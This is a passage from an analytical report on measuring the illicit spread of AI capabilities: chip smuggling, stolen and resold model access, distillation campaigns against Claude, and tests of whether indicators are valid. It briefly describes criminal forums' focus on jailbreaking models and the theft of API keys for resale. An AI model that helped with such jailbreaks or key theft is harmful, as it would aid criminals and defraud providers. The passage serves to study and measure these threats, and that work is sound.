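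The Megaspeed case shows how closely smuggling and renting can be connected. Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek report on a Reuters investigation, describes internal records of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware, including deals with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The records don't show whether the hardware reached China or who used it. If it stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used it remotely, it belongs in an estimate of rented computing power, and much of that use was lawful at the time. The United States tightened its licensing rules for chips in Southeast Asia on 19 November 2026. Smuggling could therefore increase because renting has become harder, even if Chinese companies' total computing power doesn't grow.

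The total also counts delivered chips whether or not they work. Nvidia wouldn't service a large cluster of smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk notes that it is unclear how well other engineers could repair one. The total excludes memory smuggled separately from chips.

The total also doesn't show what the chips are used for. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry, but that doesn't establish whether they used the chips for weapons research or coursework. In December 2025, The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had developed a new model on thousands of smuggled chips. Nvidia called such claims "far-fetched", according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still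 Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. Even if the report is right, 5,000 chips would be about 1% of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers delivered.

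## Measuring resold model access and illicit distillation

Resold access to a model has no serial number or customs record to trace, but sellers have to find customers, so they post prices and advertise on forums. Outsiders can sometimes see this activity, as well as sellers' tests of stolen keys and their lists of users. The evidence suggests that the market grew in 2026, but it is much less useful for estimating how large the market is or how many of its customers are dangerous.

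Security firms often call the theft of model access "LLMjacking", but they also use the word for the theft of computing power. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes criminals who sell stolen logins for commercial AI services, and others who break into a company's cloud servers and run their own models there at the company's expense. A count of LLMjacking incidents therefore mixes stolen access to a provider's model with stolen computing power, which may be used to run an open-weight model that anyone could have downloaded.

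### Prices

In November 2026, Google and its Mandiant unit described a service called Jet Night, which sold unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription would cost between $100 and $250, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. Google inferred from the gap that Jet Night could profit only by using stolen keys.

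A low price isn't enough to show that a reseller uses stolen keys, because resellers have other sources of cheap access. *Free tokens for sale*, a report by the sign-in software company Okta, describes a service called Poison Claude that charged 5–15% of the official price for Claude. Its operators said they collected the $100 in free credits that Amazon gives to new cloud accounts. Another service, Ecomagent, claimed to use credits meant for start-ups. These schemes probably break the providers' terms, but they don't require stolen keys.

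Stronger evidence about Jet Night comes from Google, which found a thief who supplied it. The thief used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night also announced several outages, probably because victims had revoked their keys. But the victim's bill is a poor guide to the size of the market, because at Poison Claude's rates, $1 million worth of use would bring in only $50,000 to $150,000.

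Discounts vary widely. Jet Night's was between 40% and 76%, Okta found services that offered 70–90%, and LB.ua reports that Google found some as high as 97%.

A fall in the price of stolen access may mean that access has become more plentiful, that fewer people want it, or that sellers are passing off a cheaper model as a better one. The number of sales can help distinguish these explanations.

| Cause | Price | Sales |
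|---|---|---|
| Thieves supply more keys | Falls | Rise |
| Fewer people want access | Falls | Fall |
| Sellers secretly deliver a weaker model | Falls | Rise until customers notice |
| Providers cancel accounts sooner | Rises if accounts become scarce, falls if buyers expect them to fail | Usually fall |

ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, a Japanese article on Google's September 2026 threat report, says that the numbers of buyers and sellers of AI accounts both rose sharply on the forums Google monitors, and that the average price more than doubled during 2026. More sellers would normally push the price down, so demand probably grew faster than supply.

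The average price could also have risen because the mix of accounts sold changed. Jamie Collier, a Google analyst, told journalists that private accounts fetch little on criminal forums but company accounts are worth paying for, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*. Suppose a private account costs $10 and a company account costs $100. If company accounts go from 10% of sales to 40%, the average price rises from $19 to $46, even though neither kind has become more expensive.

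Prices can rise while discounts stay deep. A $200 subscription sold at a 97% discount costs $6. If that price doubled to $12, the discount would still be 94%.

An advertised price can also overstate the discount, because the seller may not deliver the model the customer paid for. If a reseller charges 20% of the official price but sends half of its customers' requests to a nearly worthless model, the real discount is closer to 60% than 80%. Outages have a similar effect. A $60 plan that works for only half the month costs as much per usable day as a $120 subscription, which is within the range of legitimate prices.

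Some cheap offers may not involve diverted access. The reseller CloseRouter listed the Chinese model GLM at $0.053 per million input tokens, 95% below the official service's price of $1.12. But GLM is an open-weight model, so a reseller can run it without anyone's API key.

A useful price series for resold access would need test purchases. Researchers could buy the same plan from the same sellers every month, check which model responds and record how long the access lasts. They would also have to track prices separately for private accounts, company accounts and API keys.

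### Accounts sold

Kasada, which sells protection against bots, counts sales on the criminal marketplaces it monitors. It reported that average sales of paid AI accounts rose from six a day in late 2025 to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026. Its *Q2 2026 Threat Report* then gave a total of just over 14,000 for the second quarter, or about 154 a day.

Sales of AI accounts fell 96% in one quarter, though Kasada describes this as a spike turning into "a steady, high-volume market". Sales were still about 26 times their level in late 2025. The number of active sellers across the wider market for accounts barely changed, from 6,189 to 6,076, which makes it less likely that Kasada had lost coverage of part of the market. But about 94% of the AI accounts sold in the second quarter were for ChatGPT products, so a change in the supply of one company's accounts could have caused much of the swing.

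The totals for the first quarter are hard to reconcile too. An average of 3,845 a day implies about 346,000 AI accounts over the quarter. Kasada's *Q1 2026 Threat Intelligence Report* gives 564,000 stolen accounts of all kinds and $1.2 million in revenue, while the company's blog post gives 13.2 million sales of accounts with some form of verification, worth $24.6 million. These figures must use different definitions, so a trend drawn from a mix of them could be misleading.

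### Talk on criminal forums

Bitsight, another security company, analysed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Discussion of AI grew by 45%, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*. The most common subject was jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules, and discussion of it grew by roughly three-quarters.

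Bitsight compared these figures with mentions of ordinary criminal terms on the same forums. Mentions of phishing fell by 8.5%, and those of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, fell by 49%. The measured growth in talk about AI therefore depends heavily on the comparison term. It was 58% relative to phishing and 184% relative to ransomware.

Ransomware is the worse yardstick because criminals had reasons to stop discussing it openly. The police seized RAMP and LeakBase, two criminal marketplaces, in early 2026, and Rapid7's *Quarterly Threat Landscape Report* says this pushed criminals towards smaller communities. *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that brokers who sell ransomware gangs access to companies' networks also left public forums to make their deals. Anyone tracking ransomware by forum mentions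 would have concluded that it was in decline, although claims of extortion reached a record that year.

Forum discussion of open-weight models may rise while people are learning to use them and fall once they know how. Bitsight found that mentions of these models, such as GLM and DeepSeek, rose sharply, and that skilled forum members were moving towards them. But Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* points out that people who run models on their own machines no longer need to buy access on public forums or talk to developers there.

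The volume of forum discussion also rises in response to news. Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets* (2026) reports that Flashpoint counted about 362,000 criminal discussions of AI in November 2025 and roughly 6 million in December. The number of people misusing AI is unlikely to have risen sixteenfold in a month. The Russian security firm Bi.Zone saw a surge at the same time in its own, much smaller collection of about 7,400 messages, and attributed it to the release of several major models, including Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which forum members were trying to jailbreak.

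Bi.Zone found that 77% of the messages it analysed were about jailbreaks, 22% were about uncensored models and only about 1% were about using AI in the stages of an attack, according to CNews' *Теневой ИИ* (2026). Bi.Zone also found that code from jailbroken models usually didn't work.

Flashpoint's total of 1.5 billion discussions for the year is inconsistent with the monthly figures. Even twelve months at December's peak of 6 million would total only 72 million. The yearly and monthly figures may count different things, such as messages and threads.

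Keyword counts can include mentions that have nothing to do with AI. Bitsight found 5.1 million mentions of Gemini on the forums and Telegram channels it monitors, compared with 1.4 million of ChatGPT and 656,000 of Claude, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But Gemini is also a cryptocurrency exchange and a star sign, and Claude is a first name. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* (2026) describes a study of 163 discussion threads from 21 forums in the first seven months of 2025. Among the threads that mentioned lawful AI products, ChatGPT came up in 52.5%, DeepSeek in 27.9% and Claude in 19.7%, and Gemini wasn't among the top four. Gemini may have become more popular with criminals since then, but ambiguous keywords are a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference.

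The criminologist Benoît Dupont, a co-author of that study, suggests tracking the share of criminal products whose sellers claim to use AI. This is better than counting mentions because a share depends less on how many forums the researchers can see. Dupont acknowledges that advertising doesn't prove adoption. He expects sellers to be open about using AI because it gives them a competitive advantage, but that also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Rapid7 describes many criminal AI services as short-lived, deceptive or opportunistic rebrands. The share could therefore rise because more sellers add "AI" to their product names, without any change in what criminals can do.

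### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, looks like a carelessly exposed AI system and records everyone who tries to use it. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine reports an average of 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of recording.

The decoys also connected thefts to sales, which prices and forum posts can't do. One set of machines scanned the internet for exposed AI systems, another tested whether those systems worked, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold access to more than 30 providers' models at 40–60% off.

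The 35,000 sessions are a weak measure of the size of the resale trade. One automated scanner can start thousands of sessions. The total also depends on how many decoys the researchers set up and how tempting they look, so doubling the number of decoys could roughly double the number of sessions. Some sessions also came from outside the resale trade. By the end of January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign to find ways into companies' internal systems.

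Decoys have the advantage of not depending on a provider's enforcement effort. If researchers ran the same decoys every month and counted separate operators, the trend would give some indication of whether this one method of theft was growing. The counts would still leave out criminals who use stolen passwords or open accounts with free credits.

Researchers could also measure access through stolen keys by planting decoy keys with a low spending limit in public software code and timing how long it takes for someone to use them. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which thieves connected an exposed key to a reseller's service within minutes. Because the researchers would know how many keys they had exposed, they could calculate the fraction that thieves found.

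Okta counted attempts at a different stage, the opening of fake accounts. It recorded over 105,000 automated attempts to sign up to one AI video service from 251 internet addresses. Okta's report gives the period as June 2023 to July 2026, which would be about 93 attempts a day. But *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) gives the period for the same figure as one month of 2026, or about 3,500 attempts a day, so the "2023" is probably a misprint.

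### Exposed and leaked records

Resellers sometimes expose their own customer records by mistake. Poison Claude left open a status page that listed 881 users, 872 of them active. Ecomagent made a similar mistake, and The Hacker News reports that it had nearly 970 users.

These figures come from the operators' own systems, so they don't require estimating customer numbers from posts or sessions, but they are still hard to interpret. Very few online services have 99% of their users active at once, so "active" may only mean that the account hasn't been suspended. A customer can also hold several accounts, share one with a whole office, or resell access to it.

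The two services are also unlikely to be typical. Okta found more than half a dozen such services and says they are a fraction of the total. Seven services with 900 users each would have 6,300 in total, but operators who leave a status page open may be smaller and less careful than the rest. Okta also thinks the Chinese-language market is much larger than the English-language one it examined. Poison Claude has since closed its status page, so nobody can repeat the count to see whether the service grew.

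A 2026 breach of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription tiers of about 19,000 users. This is a more useful source than a status page because researchers could use the payment data to separate paying customers from people who only signed up. Until someone does that, 19,000 is better read as an upper limit on the service's customers than as a count of criminals. Journalists, police officers and security researchers also sign up for such services, and some customers probably used more than one address.

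Other leaks contain evidence of what people did with the access. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) describes seven exposed servers linked to members of two ransomware groups. The servers held conversations with AI models alongside stolen credentials and 46 versions of the program that locks victims' files. This is good evidence that working criminals use AI, but seven servers found because their owners were careless can't show how many others do.

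Researchers can also measure how much stolen access is available. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy passwords and other login data from infected computers. Criminals sell this data in bundles and give some away as samples. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* analysed one free sample from August 2026, which covered 5,871 infected computers. The sample contained 561 session tokens, the small files that keep a user logged in, for Anthropic's services. These came from 404 computers, about 7% of the total, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. Okta also found 24 working API keys for four other AI services.

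Flashpoint estimates that infostealers infected 11.1 million computers in 2025, according to Help Net Security. At Okta's rate, those computers would have yielded about 45,000 working keys, but this is a rough extrapolation. The true number could be higher, because criminals may give away their least valuable data, or lower, because many keys would have stopped working during the year. The estimate also includes keys that nobody ever used.

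### What the buyers want

Many customers in this market have no harmful aim, though nobody has published a reliable estimate of their share. Unit 42 finds that many users of Chinese resellers are developers looking for cheap access. Okta lists cost first among buyers' motives, followed by access from countries where the models are unavailable. Kirk adds that some people may not realise buying discounted access breaks the provider's terms, because the sellers' websites look professional.

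Resellers' business practices fit this picture. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes sellers who advertise on the shopping site Taobao and take payment through WeChat or Alipay. These payment services are tied to the buyer's identity, so people planning a serious crime would have good reason to avoid them. Poison Claude's customers are harder to judge. Okta found the service through criminal forums and messaging apps, and it accepted only cryptocurrency, but its instructions were for connecting Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool.

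Some buyers want access for attacks. Bitsight found a seller offering MONST3R-AI, a hacking tool where the buyer pastes in stolen keys and a list of targets. The seller claimed the tool had found 1,072 weaknesses on 199 computers, but Bitsight couldn't verify this.

A provider could identify traffic from known resellers and review a random sample of their customers to estimate what share have harmful aims. If reviewers looked at 300 customers and found none with a harmful aim, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, or about 1,000 people in a market of 100,000 customers.

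### Distillation counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts of illicit distillation. In February 2026, it reported that three Chinese labs had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it reported over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, whose campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. These figures don't show that distillers became more efficient, because the first account count is a total for three labs and the second covers only the peak of Alibaba's campaign.

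The two totals cover different campaigns. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the February total came from MiniMax, and the rest came from DeepSeek and Moonshot. None came from Alibaba, so comparing the two totals mostly compares MiniMax with Alibaba.

The account figures also measure different things. The 24,000 covers all the accounts that the three labs used, over a period Anthropic didn't specify. The 3,500 counts only the accounts Alibaba used at the peak of its campaign. One of Alibaba's two pools alone had nearly 5,000 accounts, and Anthropic didn't publish the size of the other. Because the 151 million exchanges went through every account Alibaba used over three months, dividing them by 3,500 overstates the exchanges per account, giving about 43,000 compared with the February figure of 667.

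Anthropic's September report gives a period for each of the labs it counted, so a reader can at least calculate daily averages.

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
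| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but its daily average is less than a third of DeepSeek's. Neither ranking is reliable, because Anthropic may have chosen a particularly busy two-week period for DeepSeek.

Both reports give totals for two labs, which allows a fairer comparison. Moonshot's total rose from 3.4 million exchanges to 23 million, and DeepSeek's from 150,000 to 12.1 million. Increases this large probably reflect some real growth. But the February figures have no stated period, so we can't calculate a growth rate, and part of the increase may be due to Anthropic strengthening its detectors between the reports.

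The number of exchanges is also an imprecise measure of how much useful training data a lab obtained, because a million exchanges could contain a million useful examples or far fewer. Anthropic found that Moonshot passed customer requests to Claude and saved at least some of them, though perhaps not all, for training. DeepSeek also relayed its customers' requests. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Another lab sent over 12,000 requests to test different ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, and most of them failed.

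The counts miss some distillation because labs can also buy saved transcripts, as SenseTime did. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' conversations. Anthropic published no totals for either. If Alibaba switched to buying transcripts, its count would fall sharply even if it trained on as much of Claude's output as before.

The accused labs have offered little to check these figures against. None of the three named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Google describes a broader group of distillers. ITPro reports that the attempts Google blocked in 2025 came from private companies and researchers around the world, not state-backed hacking groups. Anthropic's narrower definition may partly explain the difference.

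Measuring a trend would require totals for the same labs over periods of equal length, from a detector that stays the same or runs alongside its replacement. Publishing the amount of text as well as the number of exchanges would help, as would separating answers that a lab saved from those it only passed on. Even then, the count would measure copying, not whether the copies give a model dangerous abilities.

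### Who publishes the figures

Almost all of these figures come from companies with something to sell, and enforcement affects some of them much more than others.

| Measure | Publisher's interest | Effect of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Google's prices | Sells cloud services and incident response, and owns one of the models on sale | Revoked keys can push prices up or down |
| Kasada's account sales | Sells protection against bots | Bans and marketplace closures change what is on sale |
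| Forum counts by Bitsight, Flashpoint and Bi.Zone | Sell threat intelligence | Takedowns push discussion out of sight |
| Pillar Security's decoy sessions | Sells protection for AI systems | Little, unless someone shuts down the scanners |
| Okta's user counts and infostealer data | Sells sign-in software | Little effect on the count itself, though bans may drive users away |
| Anthropic's distillation counts | Owns the model that the labs copied | Direct, because it counts only what it detects |

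Figures from companies with a commercial interest can still be accurate. Security companies can see forums and break-ins that academics can't, and Okta explains its methods in enough detail for others to repeat much of its infostealer analysis. Commercial interest is more likely to bias which figures companies put in the headline. Unit 42's warning about stolen keys begins and ends with advertisements for its owner's products, and Anthropic's February post used its findings to argue for export controls on chips.

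Publishing the same measure every quarter limits this bias, because readers can soon compare an exceptional figure with others. Kasada's own total for the second quarter is the best reason not to rely on its 640-fold increase.

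## Testing whether an indicator tracks capability flows

To test whether an indicator tracks the illicit spread of dangerous AI capabilities, researchers have to compare it with something they know from another source. The five tests below are ordered from strongest to weakest. Whoever runs one should state beforehand what result would count against the indicator, because almost any movement in it is easy to explain afterwards.

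### Planted cases

The best test is to create cases and count how many the indicator detects. Researchers could make the test purchases described earlier from 50 resellers and later ask the provider which of the resellers' accounts it had banned. Suppose it had banned 10 of the 50 in one year and 20 of a different 50 in the next. Its detection rate would have roughly doubled, so a doubling of its total bans would not be evidence that reselling grew. With only 50 purchases a year, the true improvement could be from almost none to nearly fourfold, so a real programme would need more purchases.

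A ban count fails this test if the provider finds hardly any of the planted accounts, or if the fraction it finds rises and falls with the count. Decoy keys can test a count of stolen keys in the same way. If thieves start using a planted key within minutes and the provider never flags it, the count misses that kind of theft.

For the origin share, researchers can also catch confident mistakes by planting cases of known origin among the real ones they give investigators. An investigator who names the wrong model in one of every five planted cases has probably done the same in real cases.

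Estimates of chip smuggling are harder to test because researchers can't lawfully smuggle chips. But an undercover buyer inside China, where the trade is legal, could note the chips' serial numbers and check whether the manufacturer's records still list them as being in Malaysia.

Researchers are probably worse at hiding than professional resellers. The recovery rate is therefore likely to be too high for the most careful operators.

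### Facts that come out later

Indictments, leaks and company disclosures sometimes show what was happening while an indicator was in use. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that Chinese distributors began selling Nvidia's B200 chips in May 2025. Eight months after that report, prosecutors published the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI reads it as confirming that B200 diversion began in April. On that reading, the journalists identified the right product and were within about a month of the start date.

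Counts of distillation have tracked capability flows less well. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a blog post, argued that labs at China's big technology companies needed distillation less because they had plenty of their own data, and noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of them. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's letter to a Senate committee described about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic's figure for Alibaba was over 151 million exchanges, though the two counts may cover different periods.

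Alibaba may have started distilling Claude before Anthropic's first count in February. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, dates Alibaba's distillation to late 2025. If that is right, Anthropic missed what later became the largest campaign on record in its February count.

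An indicator fails if later evidence shows that traffic was heavy while the indicator stayed low. Passing is weaker evidence that the indicator works, because prosecutors mostly reveal schemes that somebody detected, and the undetected schemes would count most against it.

### Dated shocks

A sudden change in policy should affect some indicators and not others. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with a Commerce Department directive, and it restored access on 1 July. The table shows how each indicator should respond if it works.

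| Indicator | H20 ban, April to July 2025 | Fable and Mythos suspension, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip prices and sellers in China | Rise from April, ease after July | Little change |
| Chip indictments | No change for many months | No change |
| Prices of resold access | Little change | Offers of Fable disappear and the next-best models cost more |
| Exchange counts | Little change | Exchanges with Fable stop, then resume in July |
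| Ban counts | Little change | Unclear, since users may move to other accounts or leave |
| Origin share | No prediction | No prediction |

The Financial Times examined the H20 ban and reported $1 billion in smuggled chips and soaring demand for the B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Grey-market demand appeared to fall after the ban ended, according to Epoch AI. China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether smuggling picked up again.

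This is roughly the expected pattern, but without the figure for the previous three months, we can't tell whether a billion dollars in three months is a rise. The B200 was also new, so its sales might have risen that spring without any ban. Monthly prices for the older H100 would be a better test, because smugglers had been selling it in China since well before the ban.

Epoch AI's model assumes larger sellers during the ban months, so citing the resulting increase in its estimate as evidence of the ban's effect would be circular.

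The Fable suspension could be an even better test. If it covered every customer, any reseller who still delivered "Fable" in those weeks was delivering something else, and a single test purchase would have exposed the fraud. Anthropic could also check whether known distillers' exchanges with Fable stopped when the suspension began and restarted when it ended. Its published totals for Alibaba and Moonshot can't show this because each covers May to July as a whole. Kasada's sales figures are quarterly, so they combine the suspension with April and May.

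Either of two events in June 2026 could have caused a drop in resold access to Claude. OpenAI cut off users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that matched leading American models in two outside security evaluations and cost about half as much to run, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

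Buyers may also have found a lawful route. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Export controls allowed this. If buyers switched to this route, an indicator of illicit traffic would fall even though they were still getting the capabilities.

### Agreement between measures

Two indicators that rise and fall together are more convincing than one if their errors are independent. If each indicator is the true flow plus its own independent noise, and the flow and the noise have equal variance, the correlation between the indicators will be 0.5. The correlation will be the same if neither indicator follows the true flow but half of the variance in each comes from a shared source, such as news coverage.

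The advisory and Anthropic's reports accuse many of the same labs, but the agencies may have got some of their information from Anthropic, in which case the agreement adds little. Research papers from China don't have this problem. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese academics' own findings that Chinese models were distilled from Western ones. These findings support the claim that distillation happens, but not any particular count of exchanges.

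A stricter check would compare the labs' exchange counts with how closely their models' answers resemble Claude's, since the two measures have different weaknesses. If the models from the labs with the most exchanges resembled Claude no more than other labs' models did, the count would be a poor measure of how much those labs had copied.

### Later harm

The weakest test is whether an indicator predicts harm. If resold access matters to attackers, data on a jump in sales in the spring should help forecast summer attacks more accurately than past attacks alone would allow. The indicator fails if adding it doesn't improve the forecast.

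A good indicator might fail this test because a warning can prompt companies to fix their systems before anyone attacks them. A bad one might pass if the same security firms count both sales and attacks, because hiring more staff could raise both counts. The test is still worth running over several years, since governments care about diffusion because of the harm it may cause.

### What distillation adds

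An indicator could track access perfectly and still mislead about capability. The September 2026 advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI set off a dispute about this. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

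China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai says Washington has used the issue to align Congress and the executive branch. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the distillation took place.

The advisory has errors of its own. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but Epoch AI's table of release dates puts GPT-5 in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The end date is probably the error, since DeepSeek was still releasing versions of its V3 model that December. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model, so using it wasn't necessarily illicit.

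The main weakness is inferring importance from scale. A lab may send millions of requests because they are cheap, not because it depends on them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes a similar inference when it argues that the campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't paying off. Campaigns can pay off without being central to a lab's work.

CNAS also cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It says that even split three ways, this exceeds "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train DeepSeek-R1. But each equal share would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times as many, or about one order of magnitude. The actual split was also far from equal, with DeepSeek accounting for only 150,000 of the exchanges. At the same average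 number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would be about 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 6.4 billion used for R1.

Several researchers think distillation matters less than it used to. Labs first train a model to imitate good answers, then let it learn by trial and error, rewarding it when it solves a problem. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert argues that copied answers help mainly with the imitation stage, while trial and error now accounts for more of the final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, makes the same argument and points out that DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without any copied reasoning examples. Both writers know the training process first-hand, but neither is neutral, because Zyphra distils models itself and Lambert's employer, the Allen Institute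 for AI, builds open ones.

The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026, on significant amounts of data from Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have made a difference. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data and gained little from it. Lambert also remarked that DeepSeek and others had used only very small samples from Claude for the trial-and-error stage. That is harder to support since Anthropic published its much higher September count for DeepSeek, though that count may include relayed customers' requests.

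Experiments suggest that the benefit of training on another model's reasoning varies widely with the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the written reasoning of three commercial models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored between 52% and 55%, compared with 3% for a version trained only on questions and final answers. On the harder MATH benchmark, it scored 12–16%, compared with 11% for the other version.

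The size of the student model matters too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 84% on MATH, compared with R1's 97%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it scored 34%, compared with R1's 72%. Someone who tested it only on MATH would have concluded that it had gained almost all of R1's capability.

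Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a lab needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation would narrow that gap without closing it.

Kimi K3's results are consistent with this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found the model significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it failed at the hardest levels of exploit development, and suggests distillation as a possible reason. But Moonshot, its developer, may have focused on other capabilities. CNAS concedes that both explanations would produce the same pattern of scores. Telling them apart would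 require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The evidence supports describing distillation as a useful shortcut, but not as the core of Chinese AI development. This is another reason not to use exchange counts as a measure of capability.

### The head start over open-weight models

People who can't get a closed model can usually download an open-weight model that is a few months behind. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must score higher than the closed one, the lag is six months.

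Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

For cyberattacks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models were 4–7 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against whole networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6–7 months for GLM-5.3. The two institutions use different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap widened again.

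The lag limits what an illicit channel can add. If the lag is six months, stolen access to a new closed model gives a criminal roughly a six-month head start, after which much the same capability is free to everyone. One more customer buying access to a year-old model from a reseller therefore adds very little to the spread of dangerous capabilities, but a count of customers would weight that person the same as someone with early access to Mythos.

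Lawful release may well spread more dangerous capability than all illicit channels combined. Epoch AI found that the open model GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received, for about $1,000 each. Open models may not keep catching up this quickly, though. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

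### Weighting cases by uplift

A misuse case matters more if the model made a real difference to the user. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this difference harmful capability uplift and define it as a ratio:

uplift = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

A ratio of 1 means that the model didn't help, and 5 means that people did five times as well with it. They recommend three groups for each trial: people with ordinary tools such as web search, people with the model, and the model alone. The last group shows whether people are contributing anything or merely passing on the model's answers.

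Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a bioweapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills, but success at those tasks may not carry over to building a weapon. In the biology trials mentioned earlier, for example, models helped a great deal with a written plan but had no significant effect in the laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues also find that existing trials are mostly too small and too different from one another to compare. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold one.

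Uplift also depends on the user, since a beginner and a state laboratory may get very different amounts of help from the same answer. James Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time.

With such results, a compiler could replace a count of cases with a weighted total. For each type of case,

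weight = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

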